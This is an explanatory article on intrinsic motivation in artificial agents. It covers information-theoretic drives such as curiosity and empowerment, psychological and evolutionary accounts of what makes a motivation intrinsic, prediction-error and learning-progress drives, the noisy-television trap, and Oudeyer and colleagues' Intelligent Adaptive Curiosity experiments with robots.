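# Intrinsic motivation in artificial agents: what the drives are, and why they leave inference and action selection open

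## What does an agent need in order to act without a reward?

In artificial intelligence and robotics, an intrinsic motivation is a formal drive that lets an agent act without an assigned task or external reward. Curiosity is the best-known example. Information gain favours actions that help the agent learn how its world works, and empowerment favours situations in which the agent's actions have a large and detectable effect on what it later observes. Researchers have worked on such drives since the early 1990s, partly to get useful behaviour from robots and game characters without hand-written goals, and partly to explain why living things explore.

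Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues (2018) state the question behind these theories in *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape*: "Under minimal assumptions, how should an agent act?" They count active inference, a theory in which belief updating and action selection come from minimising one quantity, as one attempt to answer it. Minimal assumptions exclude knowledge of what the agent's signals mean. A robot's designer may know that the third sensor measures battery charge and that a low reading is bad, but a drive of this kind cannot use that knowledge. It has to rely on the statistics of the exchange between the agent and its surroundings, so the same formula should work for a wheeled robot or a walking one, in a maze or a kitchen.

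### The perception-action loop

Biehl and colleagues describe that exchange as a perception-action loop, a cycle that runs in discrete time steps. At time 0 the environment is in state $e_0$, which produces an observation $s_0$. This observation enters the agent's memory as $m_1$, and the agent takes an action $a_1$ based on $m_1$. The action and the old state together produce a new state $e_1$, which produces a new observation $s_1$. The agent's next memory state, $m_2$, depends on $s_1$, $a_1$ and $m_1$. The cycle repeats until a final step $T$.

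Every link in this chain is a probability, since the same push on the same door may open it on one occasion and not on another. Four distributions do most of the work:

- $p(e_t \mid a_t, e_{t-1})$, how the environment changes;
- $p(s_t \mid e_t)$, how its state shows up in observations;
- $p(m_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, m_{t-1})$, how memory changes;
- $p(a_t \mid m_t)$, how the agent acts on what it remembers.

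The first two and a starting state make up the environment, and the last two make up the agent. An action is the signal sent to the motor, so a slipping wheel is part of the environment, and so is a smudged lens. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on information-driven behaviour, treats sensors and actuators as the agent's embodiment, which limits how it can explore, act and learn. Two robots in the same room, one with a camera and one with a single bumper, therefore have different loops.

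The agent never has direct access to $e_t$. A camera image of a door may match a dozen places in a building, each requiring a different move, and only the history of earlier observations and actions can help to tell them apart. Biehl and colleagues simplify the problem by giving their agents a perfect memory, which keeps every past observation and action. Storage then grows only in proportion to time, and the main computational burden is working out what the record implies. Once the environment and the memory are fixed, only the distribution $p(a_t \mid m_t)$ remains to be specified. A theory of how an agent should act is a proposal for that distribution.

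### What a reward does

Reinforcement learning fills it in with the help of a number. In the account that Murphy (2024) gives in *Reinforcement Learning*, the agent has a policy $\pi$, a rule that takes it from its internal state to an action, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each action in each state. (Here $s$ stands for a state that the agent can observe in full.) The best policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards,

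$$V_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is fifteen steps away and 0.84 if it is seventeen steps away, so the agent does better by reaching it sooner. The value $V$ includes both the immediate reward and the rewards likely to follow.

One of Murphy's examples is a corridor of five cells, with a reward of 1 for entering the cell at one end and nothing anywhere else. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step towards the goal is worth 1 from the neighbouring cell, 0.9 from two cells away and 0.81 from three. Because these values increase towards the goal, the agent can follow them to it. Without the reward, every action in every cell is worth zero, and the agent has no ground for preferring one to another. Many practical problems are close to this, with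 a reward of zero for almost all states and actions. Murphy calls this sparse reward and lists intrinsic reward as one of the remedies, which encourages the agent to explore and figure things out without any external signal.

"Reward-free" thus means that neither the environment nor a designer supplies a reward for a task. The agent may still compute a number for itself, and in most of the theories it does. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts intrinsic motivation and active inference among several attempts to make agents less dependent on external standards, but finds that full autonomy, in which the standards would arise from the agent's own organisation, remains out of reach. This seems broadly right, since somebody still has to choose the formula the agent uses to compute its number.

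### Three jobs

According to Biehl and colleagues, most approaches to perception and action have three steps. The agent updates its knowledge of what its actions lead to, values the expected consequences by some objective of its own, and chooses an action based on those values. In the corridor, updating means learning which cell leads to which, valuing means calculating the values 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and choosing means taking the step with the highest value.

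An agent without a reward lacks only a way to value outcomes. It can still learn the layout of a corridor, and it could still pick the best option if it had another criterion for "best". A drive such as curiosity could supply that criterion.

Choosing an action is a separate job from valuing it, because two agents that agree on every value can behave quite differently. A greedy rule always takes the option with the highest value, while other rules leave varying amounts to chance. Murphy compares two of these other rules on a pair of actions with estimated values of 4.90 and 5.10. The first acts greedily nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random, which gives the better action a probability of 0.95. The second, Boltzmann exploration, makes an action's probability rise smoothly with its value, and at a standard setting it gives the better action a probability of only 0.55.

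### Measuring uncertainty

Because the valuation may not use the meaning of signals, most intrinsic motivations use uncertainty instead: how unsure the agent is, how unpredictable its observations are, or how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Four measures of uncertainty from information theory recur throughout the subject.

Entropy measures how uncertain a random quantity $X$ is:

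$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair die $\log_2 6$, about 2.58 bits. A coin that lands heads three times in four has 0.81 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Shannon (1948) showed in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* that, apart from the choice of unit, only the entropy formula meets three requirements. The measure should change continuously with the probabilities and grow with the number of equally likely outcomes. If a choice is split into two successive choices, the original entropy should also equal the sum of the entropies of the parts, each weighted by how often it occurs.

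Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains, on average, once $Y$ is known:

$$H(X \mid Y) = \sum_y p(y)\, H(X \mid Y = y).$$

*An Introductory Review of Information Theory in the Context of Computational Neuroscience* (2011) gives the example of a die that has landed out of sight, where a bystander reports only whether the number is odd or even. Three faces remain possible, so the remaining uncertainty is $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits. Shannon proved that, on average, knowing one quantity never increases the uncertainty about another, but a single observation can leave an agent less sure than it was.

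Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies, the amount that $Y$ reveals about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

The mutual information between the die and the report is $2.58 - 1.58 = 1$ bit. The measure is symmetric, so starting from the report gives the same result. The report has an entropy of 1 bit before anyone looks at the die and zero afterwards. Two independent dice have a mutual information of zero.

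Kullback-Leibler divergence compares two distributions over the same outcomes:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x) \log_2 \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Let $q$ be the belief that all six faces of a die are equally likely, and $p$ the belief after the report "even", which assigns a probability of one third to each of 2, 4 and 6. Each of those faces has doubled in probability, so the divergence is $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. The report "odd" also gives a divergence of 1 bit. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, because it is the average of this divergence over the possible reports.

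Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, interprets the divergence as a measure of surprise. If someone expects four equally common suits from a very large deck of cards, and the deck has no black cards, the divergence is again 1 bit per card (0.69 in natural units, or nats). Under the expected suits, a hundred draws with no black cards would have a probability of roughly $10^{-30}$. Divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. It is not a true distance, because the order of the distributions matters. For a die, moving from "any face" to "even" gives a divergence of 1 bit, but the reverse comparison is infinite because "even" assigns zero probability to a 3.

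### Beliefs about a hidden world

These measures need probabilities, and the agent does not know the true ones. It uses a generative model, its internal probability model of how hidden states and actions produce observations. Biehl and colleagues write $q$ for probabilities in this model and $p$ for those of the actual world, and the two may differ. Their model has three parts, which describe the initial state, how the environment changes and how its states produce observations. Each part has parameters that the agent can learn. The model has no part for the agent's own decisions. The agent enters an action it is considering, and the model returns a distribution over what would follow.

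The prior is what the agent believes before an observation, and the posterior is what it believes afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. For an unknown $\theta$ and an observation $s$,

$$q(\theta \mid s) = \frac{q(s \mid \theta)}{q(s)}\, q(\theta).$$

A drawer holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. The agent takes one without looking, so its prior is ½ for each. Its generative model gives heads a probability of 1 for the two-headed coin and ½ for the fair one, so the overall probability of heads is ¾. The agent tosses the coin and sees heads. The posterior for "two-headed" is now $(1 \times \tfrac{1}{2}) \div \tfrac{3}{4} = \tfrac{2}{3}$. A second head would raise it to ⅘, and a tail on any toss would reduce it to zero.

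Inference about a coin is easy because the hidden fact never changes. When the environment changes state and the agent is uncertain of its rules, the exact update in Biehl and colleagues' model sums over every possible history of hidden states. With ten states and twenty time steps, that sum has $10^{20}$ terms. Practical agents instead approximate the update in one of several ways.

The coin example also shows how an agent can value actions without a reward. Suppose the agent can either toss the coin from the drawer for the first time or toss another coin that it knows to be fair. The known coin is less predictable, with an entropy of 1 bit against 0.81 bits for the drawer coin. But its toss reveals nothing hidden, whereas the mutual information between the drawer coin's toss and its type is 0.31 bits. The agent therefore tosses the known coin if it values unpredictable observations, and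 the drawer coin if it values learning about hidden facts. In both cases it has the same beliefs and chooses the action with the highest value.

Neither valuation depends on how the agent arrived at its probabilities. The agent could apply Bayes' rule exactly or approximately, and then choose actions greedily or with some randomness. Biehl and colleagues hold that, unlike active inference, most intrinsic motivations specify only how an agent values the expected consequences of its actions, and leave open how it forms beliefs and picks an action. This claim could fail if some drives need beliefs that only certain methods of inference can supply. It could also fail if the separation holds in theory but the choice of method decides most of what a working agent does.

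## What makes a motivation intrinsic?

The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, define it as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". Extrinsic motivation is doing something to obtain a separate outcome, such as money or a good grade.

Experimenters look for intrinsic motivation by removing other reasons to act. In the "free choice" measure that Ryan and Deci describe, a participant works on a task, with or without a reward. The experimenter then says the work is over, leaves the participant alone with the task and some distractions, and records how long they spend on the task. The measure only works if no other reason to continue remains. A student who keeps practising because the skill may help her career would score as highly as one who enjoys it.

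An artificial agent has no obvious counterpart to enjoyment, so researchers who wanted to build intrinsic motivation into machines have drawn on older theories of what makes an activity interesting.

### Why exploration is not like hunger

Clark Hull's theory of motivation, dominant in the 1940s, held that bodily deficits such as hunger, thirst and pain create drives, and that whatever reduces a drive rewards the behaviour that led to it. A stimulus that regularly comes before the relief becomes rewarding too. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) reviews evidence that exploration fits this theory badly. Under certain conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. Rats will also cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. Harry Harlow's rhesus monkeys spent hours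 learning to unlatch a mechanical puzzle without any food or water as a reward.

A defender of Hull could reply that exploring became rewarding by association because it had led to food earlier in the animal's life. But children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to form such an association. A learned reward also loses its power when the original reward stops following it, but exploration stays rewarding even when no food follows.

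The simplest repair was to add more drives, so psychologists proposed a drive to explore and a drive to manipulate. Robert White objected in 1959 that these were not drives in Hull's sense. They don't arise from a bodily deficit, and they fade gradually rather than being ended by something like a meal. An exploring animal also seeks novelty, which increases the supposed drive, whereas in Hull's theory only a decrease in drive is rewarding. White thought Hull's theory was incomplete, not that it was wrong about hunger.

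Other psychologists explained the motive in cognitive terms. Leon Festinger proposed that people try to reduce dissonance, the conflict between what they think and what they perceive. Jerome Kagan later proposed that they try to reduce uncertainty, by which he meant something similar. But people also seek uncertainty, for instance when they pick up a detective novel. This led to theories of optimal incongruity, which hold that the most attractive situations lie between the familiar and the bewildering.

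Dember, Earl and Paradise tested a version of this idea in 1957, in an experiment that Barto recounts. They put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. Horizontal stripes look nearly constant to a running rat, while vertical stripes keep changing. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, and few rats moved the other way. When the experimenters paired horizontal stripes with plain walls, the rats shifted towards the horizontal stripes, so the direction of the stripes did not explain the shift. The proposed explanation was that animals get used to a level of complexity and then prefer something slightly more complex.

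White proposed that animals and people want to be competent, meaning able to deal effectively with their surroundings. Ryan and Deci's work is in the same tradition, since it traces intrinsic motivation to innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness.

These theories conflict as guides to designing a robot. One implies that the robot should reduce its uncertainty, another that it should keep its uncertainty at a moderate level, and a third that it should extend its control. In *What is intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) tried to interpret the psychological accounts as reinforcement learning and concluded that these accounts were not operational and were sometimes inconsistent.

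### Homework, and the trouble with "for its own sake"

A motivation can be internal without being intrinsic. Robotics researchers commonly treated the two as the same, wrongly counting any reward the agent produced within itself as intrinsic. Oudeyer and Kaplan (2008), in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, show the difference by extending an example of Ryan and Deci's. A child who does his homework to avoid punishment by his parents has an external and extrinsic motivation. If he does it because he believes it will help him get the job he dreams of, his motivation is internal, because nobody is pressing him, but still extrinsic, because the job is an outcome separate from the homework. His motivation is intrinsic only if he does the homework for fun. A child may also have several of these motives at once.

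Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) class hunger as internal but extrinsic in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. A robot that monitors its own battery and heads for the charger also has an internal but extrinsic motivation.

The homework example still relies on the idea of doing something for its own sake, and Oudeyer and Kaplan note that a distinction drawn this way can be circular. The child who enjoys a maths problem gets pleasure from it, and pleasure looks like an outcome. To count this case as intrinsic, we have to say that the pleasure is part of the activity and the good grade is not, but that is the distinction the test was supposed to provide. The problem is worse for a reinforcement learning agent, because it does everything for the sake of a sum of rewards.

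Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, also finds the phrase useful for intuition but uninformative about how such motivations work or what they do. Baldassarre instead defines them by their function, as processes that can drive an agent to acquire knowledge and skills when extrinsic motivations are absent. Oudeyer and Kaplan define them by what the agent computes.

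### Comparing information

Their definition builds on the work of Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity. Berlyne thought that exploration depends mainly on properties such as novelty, surprisingness, incongruity, complexity and ambiguity. He called these "collative" because each depends on collating, or comparing, pieces of information. Novelty comes from comparing a stimulus with earlier ones, surprise from comparing it with an expectation, and complexity from comparing the parts of a single pattern. Berlyne also pointed out that information theory can describe all of these properties, provided the probabilities are the subject's own. In Biehl and colleagues' notation, those probabilities belong to $q$, not $p$.

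Oudeyer and Kaplan call an activity or situation intrinsically motivating when it is interesting mainly because of how information from different stimuli compares, regardless of what those stimuli mean. A measure that depends on knowing that a particular channel carries energy, temperature or colour is therefore not intrinsic. Searching for surprising situations of any kind is intrinsically motivated, while searching for food or water to keep the body in balance is not.

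One can apply the definition by swapping the labels on the agent's signals. Suppose a robot's battery sensor is rewired so that "full" reads as "empty" and "empty" reads as "full". If the robot seeks surprise and learns its expectations with the new wiring, it behaves as before, because a signal's entropy depends on how probable its values are, not on what they are called. If the robot seeks a reading of "full", it now runs its battery down.

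Many robots measure surprise as the distance between a predicted and an actual reading, which makes it less independent of what the readings mean. Changing one sensor's units from metres to millimetres multiplies its errors by a thousand, and the robot may then attend to little else, so someone has to decide how much each sensor counts.

Oudeyer and Kaplan sort the measures that fit their definition into three classes:

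- **Knowledge-based** measures compare what the agent observes with what it knows or predicts. Seeking surprise belongs here, and so does seeking situations in which predictions are improving.
- **Competence-based** measures compare a goal that the agent has set for itself with how closely it gets there. A robot might practise the reach that it is currently getting better at, and it does not matter what it is reaching for.
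- **Morphological** measures compare signals that arrive at about the same time, regardless of what the agent has learned. An example is a preference for moments when many sensors and motors vary together.

The distinction between knowledge and competence matters because an agent can be good at predicting what it cannot influence. A robot might accurately predict the movement of a pendulum behind glass without being able to affect it. Researchers also disagree about where to draw the line. Oudeyer and Kaplan list empowerment among the knowledge-based measures, but Baldassarre puts it outside the main group of "epistemic" motivations, arguing that it measures a property of the agent's actions or environment rather than how much the agent has learned.

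The definition also covers some drives that do not lead to exploration. An agent that prefers situations it can predict well compares observations with expectations, as a surprise-seeking agent does, but it tends to stay where it is. Oudeyer and Kaplan call this preference for the familiar intrinsic. It is doubtful whether it counts as intrinsic under Baldassarre's functional definition, since such an agent may learn very little.

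### The evolutionary view

Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that a sharp line separates intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. They point out that food is an object in the world, but the animal's own nervous system produces the reward signal for eating it. All reward signals are internal in this sense, so Singh and colleagues agree with Oudeyer and Kaplan that where the signal is produced cannot distinguish the two kinds of motivation. They then ask which reward signals evolution would favour.

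Their formal version has two levels. An agent $A$ learns during its lifetime from a reward function $r$, and a separate fitness function $F$ scores the resulting life history $h$. The optimal reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness over a range of environments:

$$r^*_A = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h)\right].$$

One candidate for $r$ rewards the agent for whatever counts as fitness. The optimal $r$ can never do worse than this candidate, and in two simulations by Singh and colleagues it does much better.

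In the first simulation, an agent moves around a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food, but the food escapes unless the agent eats immediately after opening the box. Fitness is the number of meals. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each assigning numbers to combinations of hunger and the state of the boxes. When food was available throughout, the best function rewarded the agent for eating, as expected, but also gave a hungry agent a reward of 0.1 or 0.2 for having just opened a box. In another version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best function again rewarded opening them, so the agent learned where they were and how to get to them before any food appeared.

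In the second simulation, a bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. It can see a worm only when it is on the same square, and each time it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The reward combines eating with a bonus of $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after one step earns no bonus, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. Over 10,000 steps, a bird rewarded only for eating caught about 1.1 worms on average, and a bird moving at random caught about 60. The best reward function led to about 409, with a weight of 0.989 on the bonus and 0.147 on eating.

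The bird rewarded only for eating did badly because it assumed that its current observation contained everything relevant, so it kept expecting food in places where it had once found some. With the bonus, the bird kept moving despite this error. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for an agent's limitations. The best reward therefore depends on which agent is learning from it, which is why $r^*_A$ has the subscript $A$. This is compatible with Biehl and colleagues' claim that a drive can be defined without specifying how an agent forms beliefs, but it suggests that the way the agent forms them affects how much the drive helps.

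On this evidence, Singh and colleagues treat the difference between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation as one of degree. Eating contributes to reproductive success fairly directly, while play contributes through a longer and less certain chain of causes. They remark that, strictly speaking, all primary rewards could be called intrinsic, since both sex and childhood play only predict evolutionary success.

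The bird's bonus would meet Oudeyer and Kaplan's test for intrinsic motivation, because it depends only on a comparison between the present action and the agent's own record. Singh and colleagues regard the reward for an open box as an intrinsic reward for play, but it fails Oudeyer and Kaplan's test because it is attached to a particular state of a particular object.

Oudeyer and Kaplan's criterion is more useful for classifying formulas because we can apply it by examining what the agent computes and from which inputs. The evolutionary criterion needs a fitness function, which an artificial agent has only if somebody supplies one. Singh and colleagues explain more convincingly why such drives exist and why a reward can be useful without being tied to an immediate need. Barto suggests that the two views may be compatible. An animal's memory and expectations are part of an internal environment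 that changes little from one generation to the next, so we might expect evolution to produce rewards that depend on them.

### Three meanings of "reward-free"

Every reward signal is internal on Singh and colleagues' account, so the term "reward-free" can be misleading. It usually means that there is no task reward. Baldassarre gives the example of a robotics competition in which a simulated arm first plays with objects without receiving a goal or a reward. The organisers later ask it to recreate certain arrangements of the objects, to test what it has learned. The rules of the first phase don't prevent the robot from rewarding itself for novelty.

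A robot that does so is maximising a self-computed reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning can handle this without modification, since, as Barto puts it, the learning process does not "care" where the signal comes from. Aubret and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a weighted sum,

$$r = \alpha\, r_{\text{int}} + \beta\, r_{\text{ext}},$$

where $r_{\text{int}}$ is the intrinsic reward and $r_{\text{ext}}$ the task reward. Setting $\beta$ to zero removes the task reward and leaves the self-computed one. With both weights above zero, the agent has an intrinsic motivation but is not reward-free in any sense. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* (2018) likewise allows for both uses.

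In the strictest sense, "intrinsic" means that the agent receives no reward signal at all. Such an agent may have no motivation. Edward Tolman argued that animals constantly learn maps of their surroundings, whether or not they are rewarded, and many machine learning systems correct their predictions in the same unmotivated way. These systems learn from surprise but do not act to cause it. An agent can also be motivated without a reward signal if it values its options in advance. The agent that chose to toss the coin from the drawer because it expected to learn 0.31 bits needed no reward after the toss.

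### Hunger and built-in preferences

Drives that keep the body in balance are easy to classify under most of the definitions. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, which *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applies to eating, the reward comes from keeping internal states such as energy within a suitable range. The agent computes this reward itself, but the formula has to specify which signal stands for energy and what level is healthy, so the reward is extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition. Singh and colleagues would put it near the extrinsic end of their scale because energy directly affects survival. Baldassarre adds that hunger goes away after a meal and comes back, while interest in a particular fact tends to disappear for good once the agent has learned it.

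In an earlier version of this account, Baldassarre tied extrinsic motivation to needs detected in the body and intrinsic motivation to knowledge detected in the brain. Andringa, van den Bosch and Vlaskamp (2013), in *Learning autonomy in two or three steps*, objected that this left no explicit role for how the agent appraises its environment. Taken strictly, the earlier version would also mean that extrinsic motivation begins only once the body needs something. The 2019 version partly answers the objection by including resources detected outside the body, such as the smell of prey.

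The word "homeostatic" can cause confusion because it has a second use. *Boredom-Driven Curious Learning by Homeo-Heterostatic Value Gradients* applies it to an agent that keeps to a comfort zone of predictable states. The agent's ability to predict stays steady, so this is again the preference for the familiar, which Oudeyer and Kaplan count as intrinsic.

Built-in preferences over outcomes are harder to classify because they can be written in terms of information theory. Suppose a designer gives a robot a target distribution of 90% "warm" observations and 10% "cold". The robot scores each plan by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the observations it predicts and this target, and chooses the plan with the lowest score. A plan that leads to "warm" half the time scores 0.74 bits, and one that leads to "warm" 90% of the time scores zero. If the designer swaps the two labels in the target,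 the second plan scores 2.54 bits and the robot seeks "cold" instead. Although the score is in bits, it depends on which signal the designer has marked as good, so the motivation is extrinsic by Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition.

The target could instead be the robot's own record of what it has usually observed. Swapping the labels then changes the record and the predictions together, so every plan's score stays the same. The robot prefers "warm" only because that is what it has usually observed, and the same formula now expresses an intrinsic motivation.

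## Which drives push an agent to learn?

Knowledge-based drives are the closest to everyday curiosity. Their main difficulty is that an agent may fail to predict something either because it has not learned enough yet or because there is nothing to learn. The simplest drives respond the same way to both cases, and most later ones are designed to distinguish them.

### Prediction error

The simplest drive rewards an agent for being wrong. The agent predicts its next observation, acts, and receives a reward that grows with the size of its mistake. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, trace the idea to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber on curiosity and boredom in neural controllers. Aubret and colleagues give a general form, which in the notation used so far is

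$$r_t = \left\| f(s_t) - \hat f(m_t, a_t) \right\|^2.$$

Here $f$ turns the observation $s_t$ into a list of features, and $\hat f$ is the agent's prediction of those features from its memory and its action. If a robot predicts that a wall is 2 metres away and then measures 5 metres, its reward is 9. Once it predicts the distance correctly, the reward is zero, and the robot gets more reward by going elsewhere.

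This drive requires only a predictor, such as a single neural network that gives one best guess. The squared error is also a form of surprise. If the agent's prediction is a bell curve of fixed width centered on its best guess, the surprise $-\log q(s_t \mid m_t, a_t)$ equals the squared error multiplied by one constant plus another.

The choice of which features to predict matters a good deal. Aubret and colleagues report that predicting every pixel of a camera image works badly with large images, because the numerical distance between two images is a poor guide to how much the scenes differ. The intrinsic curiosity module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2017, learns its features by predicting which action the agent took from the observations before and after a step. Features that help with this task tend to describe things the agent can affect, such as its own position.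 Leaves blowing in the wind don't help, so the features omit them, and the agent gets no reward for failing to predict them.

Random network distillation, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures novelty with two neural networks. The first has fixed random weights and turns each observation into a list of numbers, and the second learns to reproduce that list. The second network's error is low on observations similar to those it has already seen and high on unfamiliar ones. The method needs this predictor, but it doesn't need to predict the future or model what the agent's actions do.

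Count-based novelty rewards unfamiliar states more directly. The agent counts its visits $N(s)$ to each state $s$ and receives a reward of $1/\sqrt{N(s)}$, which is 1 on the first visit and 0.1 on the hundredth. A simple counter is enough in a small grid, but camera images almost never repeat exactly, so an agent with a camera needs a density model to estimate how often it has seen similar images.

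Prediction error is still used as a drive. Santana, Costa and Colombini (2023), in *Learning To Explore With Predictive World Model Via Self-Supervised Learning*, combined it with a world model made of many small competing modules and tested the combination on 18 Atari games. They report that learning improved by over 40% in some cases.

### The noisy television

Suppose a curious agent explores a maze in which a television shows static. As the agent learns the maze, its prediction errors there shrink. It never learns to predict the static, so the television keeps providing a reward, and eventually the agent gets the most reward by staying in front of it. The known fair coin in the earlier example has the same effect, because each toss carries 1 bit of surprise no matter how many tosses the agent has seen.

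Hou and colleagues describe the trap as a confusion between two kinds of uncertainty, which prediction error adds together. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as the agent collects data. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and no amount of data removes it.

Even a deterministic process can act as noise if the agent can't predict it. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the example of a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but predicting it would take exact knowledge of the robot's body and the wall. A robot that seeks large prediction errors may therefore keep hitting the wall, which teaches it nothing and may damage it.

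Hou and colleagues measured the effect in MountainCar, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited during training. In a second version of the task, they gave the agent an extra control that froze the car and replaced its observations with random numbers. An agent with inverse-dynamics curiosity, the method behind the intrinsic curiosity module, covered 90.9% of the bins in the original version but only 12.8% in the noisy one. Random network distillation fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. These figures are averages over five runs. Results for random network distillation varied widely between runs, but the drop for inverse-dynamics curiosity is far too large to be due to chance.

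Inverse-dynamics features are supposed to leave out whatever the agent cannot affect, but in this experiment the agent's own action turned on the noise. Presumably the features have to represent the noise because a random observation is good evidence that the agent has just used the noise control. Aubret and colleagues note that the curiosity module remains sensitive to this kind of randomness.

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports a milder case. One room of a grid world contained a noisy television, and each of its readings counted towards the total of 371 states. An agent with random network distillation covered 91% of these states, while an agent that learned to reach a given goal covered 36%. The higher figure is a sign of the trap, because much of the extra coverage consisted of television readings. The agent with random network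 distillation spent roughly two to four times as long in that room, but its success rate at the task fell by only about 11%, against 8% for the other agent. Noise can evidently waste much of an agent's time without ruining its performance on a task, although an agent without a task has less reason to leave the television.

### Learning progress

A learning-progress drive rewards an agent for improving its predictions, not for getting them wrong. Static provides no reward in the long run because the agent never gets better at predicting it. A blank wall provides none either, since the agent soon predicts it perfectly.

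Aubret and colleagues offer a useful way to see what this drive approximates. Ideally, an agent would seek observations for which the following difference is large on average:

$$\log_2 q(s_t \mid m_t, a_t, \theta^*) - \log_2 q(s_t \mid m_t, a_t).$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the true rules of the environment. The difference is large when an observation surprises the agent but would not have surprised somebody who knew the rules. It is zero for a coin that the agent knows to be fair, because each side has a probability of ½ both in the agent's model and under the true rules.

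The agent does not know $\theta^*$, so it cannot compute this difference. Using prediction error amounts to assuming that the true rules would predict everything perfectly, which sets the first logarithm to zero and leaves only the agent's own surprise. Learning progress instead replaces the true rules with the agent's own model after further training. This model is an imperfect substitute, but training does not improve its predictions of static, so the difference disappears, as it should.

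Unlike prediction error, this drive requires the predictor to be able to learn and the agent to have some record or estimate of how well it predicted in the past.

The agent must also compare its errors on similar activities. Suppose a robot's average error is 0.8 when gripping objects and 0.1 when turning its head. If it compares its latest errors with those just before, a switch from gripping to head-turning looks like progress of 0.7, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues point out that such a robot would keep changing activities to collect these false rewards. Schmidhuber had already built a system that compared errors only within the same state. That works in a small grid world, but a robot with continuous sensors never encounters exactly the same state twice.

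### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity

Oudeyer and colleagues solved this problem with an algorithm called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, which lets the robot sort its experiences into kinds as it goes along. It works as follows:

1. The robot stores each experience as a set of sensor readings, the motor settings it chose and the readings that followed.
2. All experiences start in a single region. When a region contains too many, the robot splits it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the split that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
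3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from the experiences in that region, and its own list of past errors.
4. The robot calculates the learning progress in a region as $\bar e(t-\tau) - \bar e(t)$, where $\bar e$ is an average over about 25 successive errors and $\tau$ is typically 15. Time here counts only the actions that fall in that region.
5. To choose an action, the robot lists some candidates, finds the region to which each belongs, and takes the action from the region with the fastest recent progress. Some of the time it acts at random, so it continues to sample the other regions.

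Suppose a robot's average error has fallen from 0.30 to 0.28 in one region and from 0.90 to 0.70 in a second, and has stayed at 1.00 in a third. A robot that seeks errors would choose the third region. A robot using Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity would choose the second, where its progress is greatest at 0.20, and would leave once the error there stopped falling.

Oudeyer and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a simulated robot with two wheels and a sound generator. The robot had to predict its distance from a toy that responded to sounds. One range of sounds made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was almost always zero. Another kept the toy still, so the distance depended on the robot's own movements. A third made the toy move at random. After about 250 steps of trying everything, the robot concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it. Later it moved on to the sounds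 that kept the toy still, and it rarely made the toy move at random. Over 100 simulations, it learned to predict its distance from the still toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot that acted at random.

The playground experiment used a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys. The robot could turn its head, bash with a leg, and crouch and bite, but could not walk. It chose the settings for these movements, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the bash. Three sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of it. At the start, the robot had no information about which movements affected which sensors. Random movement would have taught it little, since most bites and bashes hit nothing.

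In one run that Oudeyer and colleagues describe, the robot first moved at random, then mostly looked around. It then bit in all directions, and later bashed without looking at anything in particular. After that it looked repeatedly around one object, learned to bite the toy that it could bite, and finally learned to bash the toy that it could bash. Nobody had programmed these stages or rewarded the robot for reaching them.

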